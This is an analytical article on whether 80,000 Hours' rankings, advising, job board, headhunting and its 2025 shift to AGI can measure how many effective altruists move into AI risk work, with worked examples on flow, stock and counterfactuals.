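# 80,000 Hours Career Data as a Measure of Effective Altruist Talent Moving into AI

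## What 80,000 Hours does and what a measure of talent flow must count

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. It developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways to do the most good with given resources. Much of the movement's funding goes to work unrelated to computers. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites bed nets, seasonal malaria medicine, payments to families who vaccinate their babies, and campaigns to build more housing. But staff at 80,000 Hours have ranked the dangers of powerful AI first among the world's problems since 2016. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), they announced that they would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at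 least as well as people.

Whether 80,000 Hours' figures are a good measure of how many effective altruists are moving into AI depends on what one wants to count and on which stage of getting a job each figure covers.

"Moving into AI" here means taking up AI risk work, which is paid work meant to reduce harm from advanced AI. It includes more than laboratory research. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* links to nine AI-focused career paths, including policy, technical research, security, hardware, advocacy, grantmaking and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training other people for the field). Support roles also count, so an accountant at an AI safety institute does AI risk work. A chip designer may or may not, depending on the purpose of the job, which is often unclear from the job title.

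### Origins, money and programmes

Ben Todd and William MacAskill were about to leave Oxford in 2011 and could not find career advice that compared jobs by how much good they did. According to the 80,000 Hours about page, they gave a lecture on their early ideas that February, after which several listeners changed their career plans and several asked for an organisation. They founded it in July, according to the EA Forum entry *80,000 Hours*, and called it High Impact Careers for about a year. The present name is a rough estimate of the hours in a career, based on 40 years of 50 weeks at 40 hours a week. A full-time team started in 2012.

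In those first years the staff strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 they favoured direct work in research, advocacy and policy instead. This change matters for any long series of data, because someone who followed the advice in 2012 might have taken a job in banking.

80,000 Hours is funded entirely by philanthropists. By January 2026 it had received about £45 million. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, more than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker whose main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Until 1 April 2025, 80,000 Hours was legally a project of Effective Ventures, an umbrella group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. On that date it split off into two British entities, a nonprofit company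 that runs the services and a charity that handles donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours (2025) told users to expect no change in the services. The new company's first directors included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and of Open Philanthropy, and a former head of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Three of the programmes reach a large audience. The website publishes career guides and "problem profiles", which each assess one world problem as a focus for a career. The podcast consists mostly of long interviews. The video team, which began work in 2025, makes documentary-style films about AI risk for the YouTube channel AI in Context.

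The other three deal with particular people and particular jobs, and since early 2026 they have formed a single team called career services. Advisers hold around 1,400 one-to-one calls a year. The job board lists a selection of other organisations' vacancies, about 5,000 a year. Headhunters send employers lists of promising candidates; 80,000 Hours paused this service in 2021 and restarted it in 2023. In a May 2026 hiring notice, Koehler described the whole team's aim as helping more people "land high-impact roles", so this team is the part of the organisation closest to the quantity of interest.

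In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gave these figures for its own growth:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.81 |
| Costs (estimate) | $3.15M | $6.66M | $10.38M |
| Website visits | 3.5M | 4.6M | 6.6M |
| Podcast listening hours (estimate) | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
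| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the organisation had 50 "primary staff" by February 2026, including 15 in operations and 12 in career services. A job advertisement from that May, 80,000 Hours' *[Closed] People Operations Associate / Specialist* (2026), gives a total of about 55. These headcounts are not exactly comparable with those in the first row of the table, because the older figures include contractors and a share of Effective Ventures' operations staff.

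The organisation and its audience have grown, but each row has causes that have little to do with where people work. Applications for advice rose tenfold in four years, while calls levelled off because the number of advisers limits them. Website visits depend partly on advertising. The marketing team spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then decided in 2025 that the advertisements were not bringing in promising users cheaply enough. Visits fell later that year when the team cut back its drive for newsletter subscribers. 80,000 Hours named that cut as the main cause, so the fall is not good evidence that fewer people were moving into AI.

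The audience of 80,000 Hours also only partly overlaps with the EA movement, because many people who use the service are not effective altruists and some effective altruists never use it. 80,000 Hours has described itself as historically the biggest single source of people learning about the EA community, so the overlap is large. But its strategy, published in May 2026, is to reach English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45 (80,000 Hours, 2026), and its staff describe the present audience as much wider than the EA community.

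### Share, flow and stock

The phrase "effective altruist talent is moving into AI" is about a flow: the number of people who start a kind of work in a given period. A bare count of starters would rise whenever the movement grew, even if members' preferences stayed the same, so the useful quantity is a share. For a year *t*,

$$s_t = \frac{A_t}{J_t}$$

where *J* is the number of effective altruists who start any job that year and *A* is the number of them who start AI risk work. A researcher who leaves one AI safety group for another has started a job but has not started AI risk work, and so adds to *J* alone.

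A stock is the number of people doing a kind of work at a given moment. Flow feeds it and departures drain it:

$$K_{t+1} = K_t + A_t - X_t + R_t$$

Here *K* is the number of effective altruists in AI risk work at the start of the year, and *X* is the number who leave that work during it. The last term, *R*, is the number of people already in AI risk work who come to count as effective altruists, minus the number who stop counting as effective altruists while staying in that work. If a hundred AI safety researchers become effective altruists, the stock rises by a hundred even though nobody has changed jobs. This is a selection effect, a change in a figure caused by who is in the count rather than by what people do.

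Share, flow and stock can move in different directions, so a rising share doesn't show that more effective altruists are moving into AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 effective altruists start jobs in one year and 200 of them go into AI risk work, a share of 20%. The next year hiring slows everywhere, and 600 start jobs, 180 of them in AI risk. The share has risen to 30%, but the flow has fallen from 200 to 180. If 1,500 effective altruists worked in AI risk at the start of the second year and 200 left during it, the stock has also fallen, to 1,480.

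The denominator is hard to estimate because there is no register of effective altruists, and the movement ranges from full-time professionals to people who once read a book about it. The *EA Survey 2019 Series*, based on a recurring voluntary survey run by the research group Rethink Priorities, tried to estimate the number of members. It estimated that about 40% of the people in several groups had answered the survey, but noted that these people were probably well above average in engagement, which makes 40% a poor guide to everyone else. Calculating the share of flow would require knowing how many members changed jobs in a particular year, not just the size of the movement.

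Neither flow nor stock measures how many moves 80,000 Hours caused. That is a third quantity, and it depends on what would have happened without the advice, listing or introduction. A doctoral student in machine learning who reads the website but would have joined a safety team anyway belongs in *A* but not among the caused moves. If a software engineer outside the movement goes into AI security because of one of the videos, 80,000 Hours caused the move, but it doesn't count in *A*.

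In notes to an interview about its history, 80,000 Hours credits its name to a paper by MacAskill, *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*. Replaceability means that an employer who loses one good applicant can usually hire the next. Anyone measuring talent flow therefore has to ask whether somebody else would have filled the post, as well as whether the person would have moved without help. The headhunting team has applied a test of this kind, looking for cases in which the employer was not already considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route.

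80,000 Hours has good reason to care most about the career moves it causes, since it uses them to judge whether it is worth its budget. An early version of 80,000 Hours' *Our impact*, with figures to April 2015, described the method as multiplying the number of significant changes of plan by the estimated counterfactual value of one change. Measuring where effective altruists work requires a different number, and data collected to assess 80,000 Hours' impact will not necessarily provide it.

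### From an opinion to a job

Several steps separate an opinion held at 80,000 Hours from a person working at an AI safety organisation. Staff form a view about which problems matter most and publish advice. A reader decides to follow it, applies for jobs, perhaps gets one, and then stays in the work or leaves.

People drop out at every step, at a rate that varies. Suppose 1,000 readers decide on a career in AI safety, 400 apply for posts and 40 get one. A year later 2,000 readers decide on it and 800 apply, but employers still have only 40 posts to fill, so the flow of talent stays the same even though intentions have doubled. 80,000 Hours reported a similar limit in mid-2025, when it said that its headhunters could easily produce 10 to 20 lists of candidates a week and that the main constraint was the number of suitable roles.

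The first step is also weaker evidence about the movement than it looks, because opinions at 80,000 Hours may differ from those of effective altruists in general. In an older EA Forum post, 80,000 Hours said that its staff followed their own best guesses, and so gave more priority to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) than they would have if they were trying to represent the community.

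A hypothetical case helps show what each kind of evidence measures. Priya is an effective altruist who works as a management consultant. In March she reads several articles on the 80,000 Hours website and has a call with an adviser, then tells 80,000 Hours that she now intends to work in AI policy instead of consulting. Over the summer she clicks on nine AI vacancies on the job board and applies for all nine, but receives no offers. In November she takes a job at a malaria charity that a friend told her about.

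| Evidence | Link in the chain | Where Priya appears |
|---|---|---|
| Published ranking of problems | Opinion and advice | Nowhere; the ranking would be the same without her |
| The organisation's effort (staff, spending, output) | Advice and its delivery | One advising call |
| Job advertisements | Openings that a reader could apply for | Nowhere in the number of vacancies; nine times in the number of clicks |
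| Reported changes of plan | Intention | One change towards AI |
| Recorded placements | Getting a job | Nowhere |
| Surveys of effective altruists | Job held on the survey date; staying, if the same people answer again | One person in global health, if she answers |

Priya adds one to the denominator of the share of flow and nothing to the numerator, so her year slightly lowers the share of effective altruists going into AI. Yet she raised three of the indicators (calls, clicks and plan changes), two of which specifically recorded interest in AI. Those indicators are not wrong, because she did intend to change career. She may try again next year, in which case the plan change will have been an early signal, but a single year's data cannot show whether it was early or false.

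If Priya had found the malaria job on the job board, which also lists vacancies in global health, she would count as a placement. A reader who treated total placements as AI placements would then wrongly count her as having moved into AI.

The opposite error is to miss people who reach AI risk work by another route. Suppose Priya's brother, also an effective altruist, hears of an opening at an AI safety group from a former colleague and takes it without telling 80,000 Hours. He belongs in the numerator, but of all the evidence in the table, only a survey could find him. How common such people are across the field is unknown, but there is a hint from 80,000 Hours' headhunting service. In *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, De Santis reported in August 2026 that even for roles the service was actively trying to fill, roughly half of the people eventually hired had never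 been in its database of more than 16,000 candidates. Some of them may well have read the website or used the job board, and not all will have been effective altruists.

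## The published ranking of world problems

80,000 Hours publishes a list of the world problems that its staff consider most pressing, and each entry links to a problem profile. Staff rank problems by where they think one more person would do the most good, given what others are already doing, so a vast problem can rank low because many people already work on it. They call this a judgement "on the margin", and it makes the ranking an awkward guide to which problems people go on to work on.

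### How the scores worked

80,000 Hours first published a numerical method for this judgement in April 2016. Coefficient Giving had created it, and 80,000 Hours developed it with the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that one extra person does is the product of three factors:

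$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in effort}}}_{\text{solvability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in effort}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets. One newcomer adds 10% to a field of ten people but only 0.0001% to a field of a million.

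These quantities vary enormously. 80,000 Hours put annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for factory farming. The scores are therefore logarithmic, and two points represent a tenfold difference. Because log(*AB*) = log *A* + log *B*, staff could add the three scores instead of multiplying the factors.

A 2017 profile of AI risk by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours shows the method at work.

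| Factor | Judgement in 2017 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1–10% risk of a serious AI catastrophe within 100 years | 15 out of 16 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million of funding a year | 8 out of 12 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1% | 4 out of 8 |
| Sum | | 27 |

On the scale rubric, 16 points means removing a 10% risk of extinction and 14 points means removing a 1% risk, so 15 points means about 3%. Doubling the effort would remove a hundredth of that, or 0.03%. The neglectedness rubric treats $10 million a year as equivalent to 100 full-time staff, so one more person is a hundredth of a doubling and would cut the risk of extinction by about 0.0003%. 80,000 Hours' conversion table gives about the same figure for a sum of 27, since it lists 0.001% for a sum of 28 and each point less means dividing by roughly three.

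80,000 Hours told readers to put no weight on the absolute figures and to use the scores only to compare problems. The staff were reasonably confident that one problem was the better choice when the gap was four points or more, and considered a gap of three or fewer closer to a tie. Some gaps implied that one problem was 10,000 times better to work on than another, which the staff didn't believe.

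Under this method, a successful recruitment drive lowers a problem's score, which matters to anyone who wants to infer talent flow from the ranking. If funding for AI safety rose from $10 million to $100 million a year and nothing else changed, its neglectedness score would drop from 8 to 6, and the sum from 27 to 25.

### From scores to one person's judgement

The total scores looked more precise than their inputs were. Solvability was the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast. In February 2017, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* reported that the percentage described above had replaced a qualitative rating of solvability, but that the scores were still difficult to assign. Scale scores depended heavily on values. The rubric gave 14 points both for removing a 1% risk of extinction and for saving a billion years of healthy life every year, so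 anyone who weighed these two outcomes differently would get a different ranking.

Readers also had trouble reconstructing the order from the short verbal ratings in the profiles. In *seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi pointed out that factory farming had ratings much like those of AI risk and nuclear security but ranked below both. Ben, a staff member, answered that the order was partly an overall judgement call. Staff rated AI and factory farming about equally for neglectedness and solvability, but thought the AI problem was 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale, mainly because of its possible effect on existential risk. That difference is worth four to six points in the logarithmic scoring, so nearly the whole gap between the two problems came from scale, the factor most sensitive to values.

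80,000 Hours later dropped the numbers. How the staff arrived at an order without them was unclear to outsiders, and in December 2023 Grilo (2023), in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank problems*, asked for a step-by-step account. Did the rankings combine the personal ratings of staff and advisers, and if so, whose, and with what weights? Grilo suspected that the rankings did much to shape careers within effective altruism, and cited the 2022 EA Survey, in which 58% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. (That figure concerns joining the movement, which is some way from choosing a problem to work on.)

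Arden Koehler, the website director, replied with an account of how the list was ordered. Koehler surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, which 80,000 Hours did not publish. As "point person", Koehler then weighed the surveys together with continuing internal discussion and decided the order, without a vote or a formula. Koehler acknowledged that this gave one person's views an outsized influence, though the aim was a list that the organisation could stand behind. The ranking started from the previous list, and so carried forward older research and the opinions of earlier staff such as Todd and Wiblin. The two research staff at the time sometimes moved a problem after rewriting its profile, but more often they changed the order first, in response to surveys, feedback or events, and revised the profile afterwards, if at all.

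Koehler said that the staff had not really based their views on the rough calculations behind the numbers, and that the results seemed more precise than they were. Scale, neglectedness and solvability still influenced the ranking substantially, but as factors the staff considered when making a judgement.

Grilo was only partly satisfied and urged Koehler to try combining the advisers' rankings by formula, as many forecasting groups do, to see whether the order changed. Grilo also suggested publishing several rankings, such as one for welfare in the next few decades and one for the risk of extinction this century, so that readers could pick the one closest to their aims. Koehler was unsure that a new scoring model was worth the research time and expected it to mislead in the same way as the old one.

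Others in the discussion asked about the advisers. Grilo described all six named on the website as quite connected to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. Koehler answered that the staff consulted many more people than they listed. Koehler said domain experts were hard to find mostly because the staff lacked contacts who were credible and willing to give their time, and that people who shared the organisation's values tended to be keener to help.

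This exchange is the best available evidence on how the ranking is made, but outsiders still cannot interpret small changes in it without seeing the surveys. When a problem moves up a place, the advisers may have changed their minds, the staff may have asked different advisers, or the point person may have weighed the same answers differently. A university teacher in the same discussion asked what percentage of the people 80,000 Hours advised ended up in global health and animal welfare, and what percentage in risk reduction. That question is closer to the subject of talent flow, but even a fully transparent ranking would not answer it.

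### The list from 2014 to 2026

Benjamin Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* describes how these priorities widened over time. In 2009, Todd and others were struck by how much further money goes in poor countries. They estimated that the world's poorest people were about 20 times poorer than poor Americans and that the best health programmes achieved perhaps five times as much as typical ones, which together made a hundredfold difference. Factory farming then looked like an even larger and far more neglected problem. Next, they considered future generations. If humanity lasts another 100 million years, with one generation per century, a million generations are still to come, and a catastrophe that ended civilisation would prevent all of them from living. This argument led to existential risks, and staff first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. *How we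 rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, in the 80,000 Hours career guide, dates the turn to AI to 2016, when staff wrote that it would probably be the most transformative technology of their lifetimes.

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, an early ranking from about 2014, gives eleven causes scores of up to five for importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness". Research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism tied for first place. The staff noted that they might be biased, since they and their parent charity worked on both. Global catastrophic risks came third, and AGI appeared only within that entry, as one example of a technology that might become dangerous.

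Two years later, AI had its own entry at the top of the list. EA Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations* records that the 2016 list had ten areas, and that 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last. AI risk has ranked first ever since, while almost everything else on the list has changed position.

| Date | Entries about AI in the main list | Main differences from the row above |
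|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | 0 of 11 | |
| 2016 | 1 of 10 | AI risk enters in first place |
| December 2023 | 1 in the ranked top group | No scores; climate change fifth; factory farming and global health outside the top group |
| October 2024 | 1 in the top group | Factory farming enters the top group; climate change leaves it |
| June 2025 | 2 | AI-enabled power grabs added; "meta" problems removed; nuclear weapons merged into great power conflict |
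| January 2026 | 2 of 8 | Order otherwise much the same |
| September 2026 | 2 of 7 | Wild animal suffering absent from the site's menu of core problems |

In late 2023 the page listed ten "similarly pressing but less developed areas" below the ranked problems, and the staff wrote that they would be equally excited to see perhaps 10–20% of readers choose some of these. It then listed ten more issues, including factory farming and global health, which 80,000 Hours described as common focuses in the EA community. The list therefore openly departed from the movement's priorities. Grilo argued to Koehler that factory farming and global health both deserved a place near the top more than climate change did.

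The next revision, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), moved partly toward Grilo's position. It placed factory farming roughly level with smaller existential risks such as nuclear weapons, though still below AI. It cited the number of animals killed each year, which is in the trillions if fish and crustaceans are counted, and the sum spent on the problem, only about $410 million. It moved climate change down to the same tier as global health. It put the chance that climate change would directly cause human extinction at less than one in a million, and stressed that annual climate finance had nearly doubled, from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion. It also created a category of "emerging challenges" for problems with few workers and no settled career paths, such as the moral status of digital minds (whether AI systems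 could deserve moral concern).

80,000 Hours revised its list in June 2025, after deciding to concentrate on AGI. According to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the old AI profile had dealt mainly with systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Staff added a separate entry, near the top, on AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize power and perhaps keep it permanently. This entry replaced "risks of stable totalitarianism", which had covered similar risks and was listed as an emerging challenge.

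The staff removed three "meta" problems from the ranking: building effective altruism, improving institutional decision making, and global priorities research. Work on these is meant to help solve other problems, and the staff had always struggled to rank them against those problems. They still thought the work very important and left the articles online. They also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, on the grounds that nuclear war is much of what makes such a conflict dangerous.

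Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced the 80,000 Hours list on 22 January in this order: power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, emerging challenges, great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health, and climate change. "Emerging challenges" is a group heading, so the list has eight individual problems. By 17 September 2026, the menu on the 80,000 Hours site showed seven "core problems", beginning with loss of control (the new name for the power-seeking entry) and extreme power concentration. It then listed six "emerging priorities": the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), AI-enhanced decision making, space governance, and catastrophic AI misuse.

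### What a count of AI entries measures

The number of AI entries, a simple index of the turn towards AI, depends first of all on the counting rule. Only two of the thirteen titles in the September 2026 menu contain "AI", and neither is a core problem. At least six entries are about AI by subject: loss of control, power concentration, digital minds, gradual disempowerment (in which competition pushes people to hand over control to AI bit by bit), AI-enhanced decision making and AI misuse. Engineered pandemics could be a seventh, because 80,000 Hours thinks AI may make biological weapons easier to build.

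AI was the subject of one entry in ten in 2016 and six in thirteen in 2026. Much of that rise could have come from splitting one AI problem into several, without anybody giving AI a higher priority. For example, the AI problem of 2017 scored 15 points for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. Suppose it were divided into two equal problems, each with half the harm and half the money. Halving the harm takes 0.6 points off the scale score, and halving the money adds 0.6 to neglectedness. If doubling the effort would still solve 1% of each part, both parts score 27, the same as the whole, and the ranking has two tied AI entries instead of one.

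An uneven division can even put a new entry above the old one. If one part has half the harm but only a tenth of the money, it scores 28.4, while the remainder scores 26.5. 80,000 Hours made a similar point about power grabs in 2025, saying that the problem was so neglected that it might deserve people's attention even more than the risk of AI takeover. Years earlier, staff had warned that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one in the 80,000 Hours framework, as malaria does compared with global health, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

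Removing and merging other entries also raises AI's share of the list. A hypothetical list of ten problems might include one on AI. Dividing that entry in two, deleting three meta problems and merging nuclear weapons into great power conflict, as 80,000 Hours did in 2025, would leave seven problems, two of them on AI. These edits alone would raise AI's share from 10% to 29%.

The staff did come to care about more kinds of AI problem. They wrote that new dangers had come into view as AI advanced, and that AGI might arrive by 2030. But the count mixes this change of opinion with a change of layout, and there is no way to separate the two.

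An entry about AI also may not lead to AI risk work. Someone who studies whether digital minds can suffer, for example, may be trying to prevent harm to AI systems rather than harm from them. 80,000 Hours also encourages people who prefer another problem, such as factory farming, to consider how AI will affect it. Some of the resulting jobs might count as AI risk work even though the original entry is not about AI.

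### Rank and where people work

AI risk already ranked first in 2017, when Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety. It still ranks first, and 80,000 Hours now estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control alone. Since AI risk's rank did not change while the field grew this much, the ranking cannot measure that growth.

80,000 Hours lowered climate change in its ranking partly because increased funding had made the problem less neglected. The demotion in 2024 therefore came as resources for climate work were growing, and was not a sign that people were leaving it. In the questions and answers that accompany the list, 80,000 Hours says that it would have to lower the rank of these problems if working on them were common sense, and that the list would need to be totally different if everyone followed its advice.

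80,000 Hours wants its readers to work on a range of problems rather than all on the top-ranked one. It aims to help a majority of those who engage with its advice to work on one of the problems in its main list, which includes global health and factory farming. It says that a reader who is far better suited to a lower-ranked problem may do a hundred times more good there, and that a large group that crowds into one field will run out of useful things to do. So even if every reader followed its advice, nobody could work out from the ranking what share of them would work on each problem.

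The lower half of the list is also out of date, because 80,000 Hours staff have not actively investigated problems unrelated to AI since April 2025. The organization warns that its views on those problems are unlikely to stay current. If global health keeps the same rank from one year to the next, that may only mean that nobody has reassessed it.

The order also depends on beliefs that many effective altruists do not share. 80,000 Hours lists the most controversial ones: that AGI may come soon and transform the world, that existential risks deserve special weight, that all future generations matter, and that it is worth working on problems where success is very uncertain. Without these, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rise. Anyone who also gave no moral weight to animals might put global health first. Someone who cared only about people alive today could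 plausibly still put AI and pandemics on top if they expected transformative AGI by 2030, so the order depends heavily on that forecast. Effective altruists who read the list but doubt the forecast have good reason to work on something else.

A change in rank shows a change in the advice that readers are about to receive. 80,000 Hours tries to divide its own effort roughly according to the ranking, though it also favours subjects on which a small team can give unusually good advice. A promotion could therefore come some years before a rise in the number of people entering a field, if readers follow the advice and employers have posts for them. AI can't be used to check this, because its rank has not changed since 2016. The best candidates are factory farming and climate change, which swapped tiers in October 2024 when climate change was demoted. If rank strongly influences career choices,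 the number of 80,000 Hours readers starting work on factory farming should have risen relative to the number starting on climate change. Climate vacancies stayed on the job board after the demotion, so a relative fall in climate careers would not simply reflect missing advertisements. But 80,000 Hours turned its attention to AGI only six months later, and any count made after that would reflect both decisions.

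## The 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. The decision changed what the organisation publishes far more than whom it helps into jobs, because its advisers and headhunters already favoured AI. But it made advice harder to get for people with other interests, so figures from before and after the announcement are difficult to compare.

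### Reasons and goals

Niel Bowerman, chief executive of 80,000 Hours since January 2024, explained the decision in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). He wrote that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms on AI had not yet taken shape, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, which it wanted to do before anything else.

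The evidence for AGI by 2030 included the views of insiders at AI companies and a forecast from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. David Mathers, a commenter on the post, objected that a system could meet much of the Metaculus question's definition of AGI by passing tests of coding and general knowledge and assembling a complicated model car, yet might still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said the main reason for citing it was to show how far forecasts had moved. Cody Fenwick, another staff member, noted that in March 2022 the Metaculus date had been around 2056 to 2058.

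The 80,000 Hours website at first gave the same date as on the forum. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It said in a footnote that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040. The staff chose a cautious date there so that the document would not need constant revision. 80,000 Hours kept its focus on AGI through these changes, so that focus evidently did not depend on AGI arriving by 2030.

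The staff set four goals for 2025. The first three were to better understand the biggest risks from advanced AI, to explain why and how people can help, and to connect users with suitable jobs. The fourth was to build an internal culture that would support the other three, with faster work, more automation and more staff.

80,000 Hours kept its existing articles and podcast episodes on other problems online but promoted them less. Its job board went on listing vacancies unrelated to AI, though it set a higher bar for them. The organisation said it still didn't think everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI. But it would do little or no research into careers in other fields, and readers could assume it would publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

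80,000 Hours judged new work by how much it would help AI go better, not by how closely it concerned AI. An article on biological weapons could qualify, so counting titles that contain "AI" would miss part of the new focus, as it does with the problem list.

### What each programme did

On 4 April 2025 Bowerman added a tentative plan for each programme, after readers had asked how much would change.

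| Programme | Before the announcement | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 40% of main-feed content on AI over two years | About 80% on AI |
| Articles | A range of world problems | New articles only on subjects relevant to AI safety |
| Video | New, with its strategy still undecided | Subjects relevant to AGI |
| Advising | Already favoured people interested in the top-ranked problems, especially AI | Much the same people, with a higher bar for those not mainly interested in AI |
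| Headhunting | Concentrated on AI because the team was small | No change |

The podcast had to change the most. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, wrote that only around 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 (32%) had been about AI, and that this didn't match the urgency the team felt. 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 lists 45 main-feed interviews for 2024, so the exact percentage depends on what counts as an episode.

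If 80% of episodes were about AI, a year of 38 episodes would have about 30 on AI and 8 on other topics, compared with 26 on other topics in 2024. But the team was also considering releasing three episodes a week, and at that pace the remaining 20% would come to about 31 episodes a year, more than in 2024. A listener who cares about global health therefore can't tell from the percentage alone how much there will be to listen to. Episodes on global health did continue. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists one from April 2026 in which 17 experts discuss the field's future.

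In a late 2025 update on the podcast, 80,000 Hours confirmed that it expected about 80% of episodes to focus on AI for the foreseeable future. Some listeners were unhappy, including one who had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years but to nobody since the change. Another thought it had become a niche programme for people who already considered AI very important, and couldn't imagine it interesting anyone new in an AI career. A member of the team replied that they had separately begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive, and would take this into account for the following year. If the second listener was right, the podcast could send fewer newcomers into AI risk work than it did before, despite doubling its share of AI content.

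The web team wrote a new section on AI, as well as problem profiles on AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment. It later revised the problem list. The career guide remained the starting point for new readers, and Bowerman expected it to keep teaching general principles. Its new edition, which 80,000 Hours planned to release with Penguin Random House in May 2026, adds two chapters on AI. By September 2026, "AI careers" was second in the website's menu, after the guide.

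Some of the newer output is not about careers. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) proposes seven projects for members of the public, most of whom cannot switch to working on AI risk full time, and stresses how much politicians fear public opinion. The article could fully succeed without moving anyone into a new job.

80,000 Hours decided to start its new video programme in mid-2024, months before the announcement. The programme's first long film, about a scenario called AI 2027, had nearly two million views in its first week in July 2025, and by May 2026 Koehler put the figure at more than ten million. By the September 2025 review, people had spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours content that year as in all of 2024, mainly because of video. That is a real change in how many people hear about AI risk, but watching a 34-minute film is a much smaller commitment than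 reading a career guide or applying for a call.

Advising changed less. The service had been getting more selective for years. 80,000 Hours' published figures work out to 38 calls for every 100 applications in 2021, 25 in 2022, 19 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. After the announcement, the team raised its bar again, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and began offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. Yet in the same review, 80,000 Hours said it expected to hold slightly more calls than in 2024. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the 20% refers only to calls with applicants and the outreach made up the difference. Advisers aimed for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026.

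Headhunting continued on a larger scale. De Santis reported 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026. The service works for organisations trying to make advanced AI go well, so its client list would be the same whether or not effective altruists were leaving other fields.

In February 2026 the podcast, video and web teams had 17 staff in total, and career services had 12. The teams that reach people long before they apply for a job changed most in 2025, because those closest to hiring had already mostly shifted their focus to AGI.

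March 2025 is a poor date for the start of the turn towards AI, since many of the staff already regarded AI risk as the top priority. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined as head of video, wrote in the comments on Bowerman's post that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. The September 2025 review reports that staff had become more energetic and excited since the decision, but warns that its brevity made it more positive than it would otherwise have been.

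### Objections and replies

Several critics on the forum agreed with 80,000 Hours about AI. The most upvoted comment under Bowerman's post came from Rockwell, who was excited about the new direction but saddened to lose a trusted service that met people "where they were" and helped them into many kinds of work. Another commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full time and still thought that central EA organisations should not commit to one cause. In the EA Survey results that zdgroff cited, most effective altruists did not have existential risk as their top cause, and about 30% said they would not have become involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause.

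Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink but hoped to reach new people too, such as older professionals who respond to urgency. Koehler also thought the total impact could still rise because some careers do so much more good than others. Messinger called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but thought the change was worth it overall.

The decision directly affected university groups. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said that his group's introductory course ended with an invitation to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. He said the organisers had already been uncomfortable about presenting the calls as good for every kind of EA career, and would now probably send people elsewhere. Neel Nanda took the opposite view, arguing that if 80,000 Hours had strong opinions about where its advice should lead, it was better to say so than to appear open to everything.

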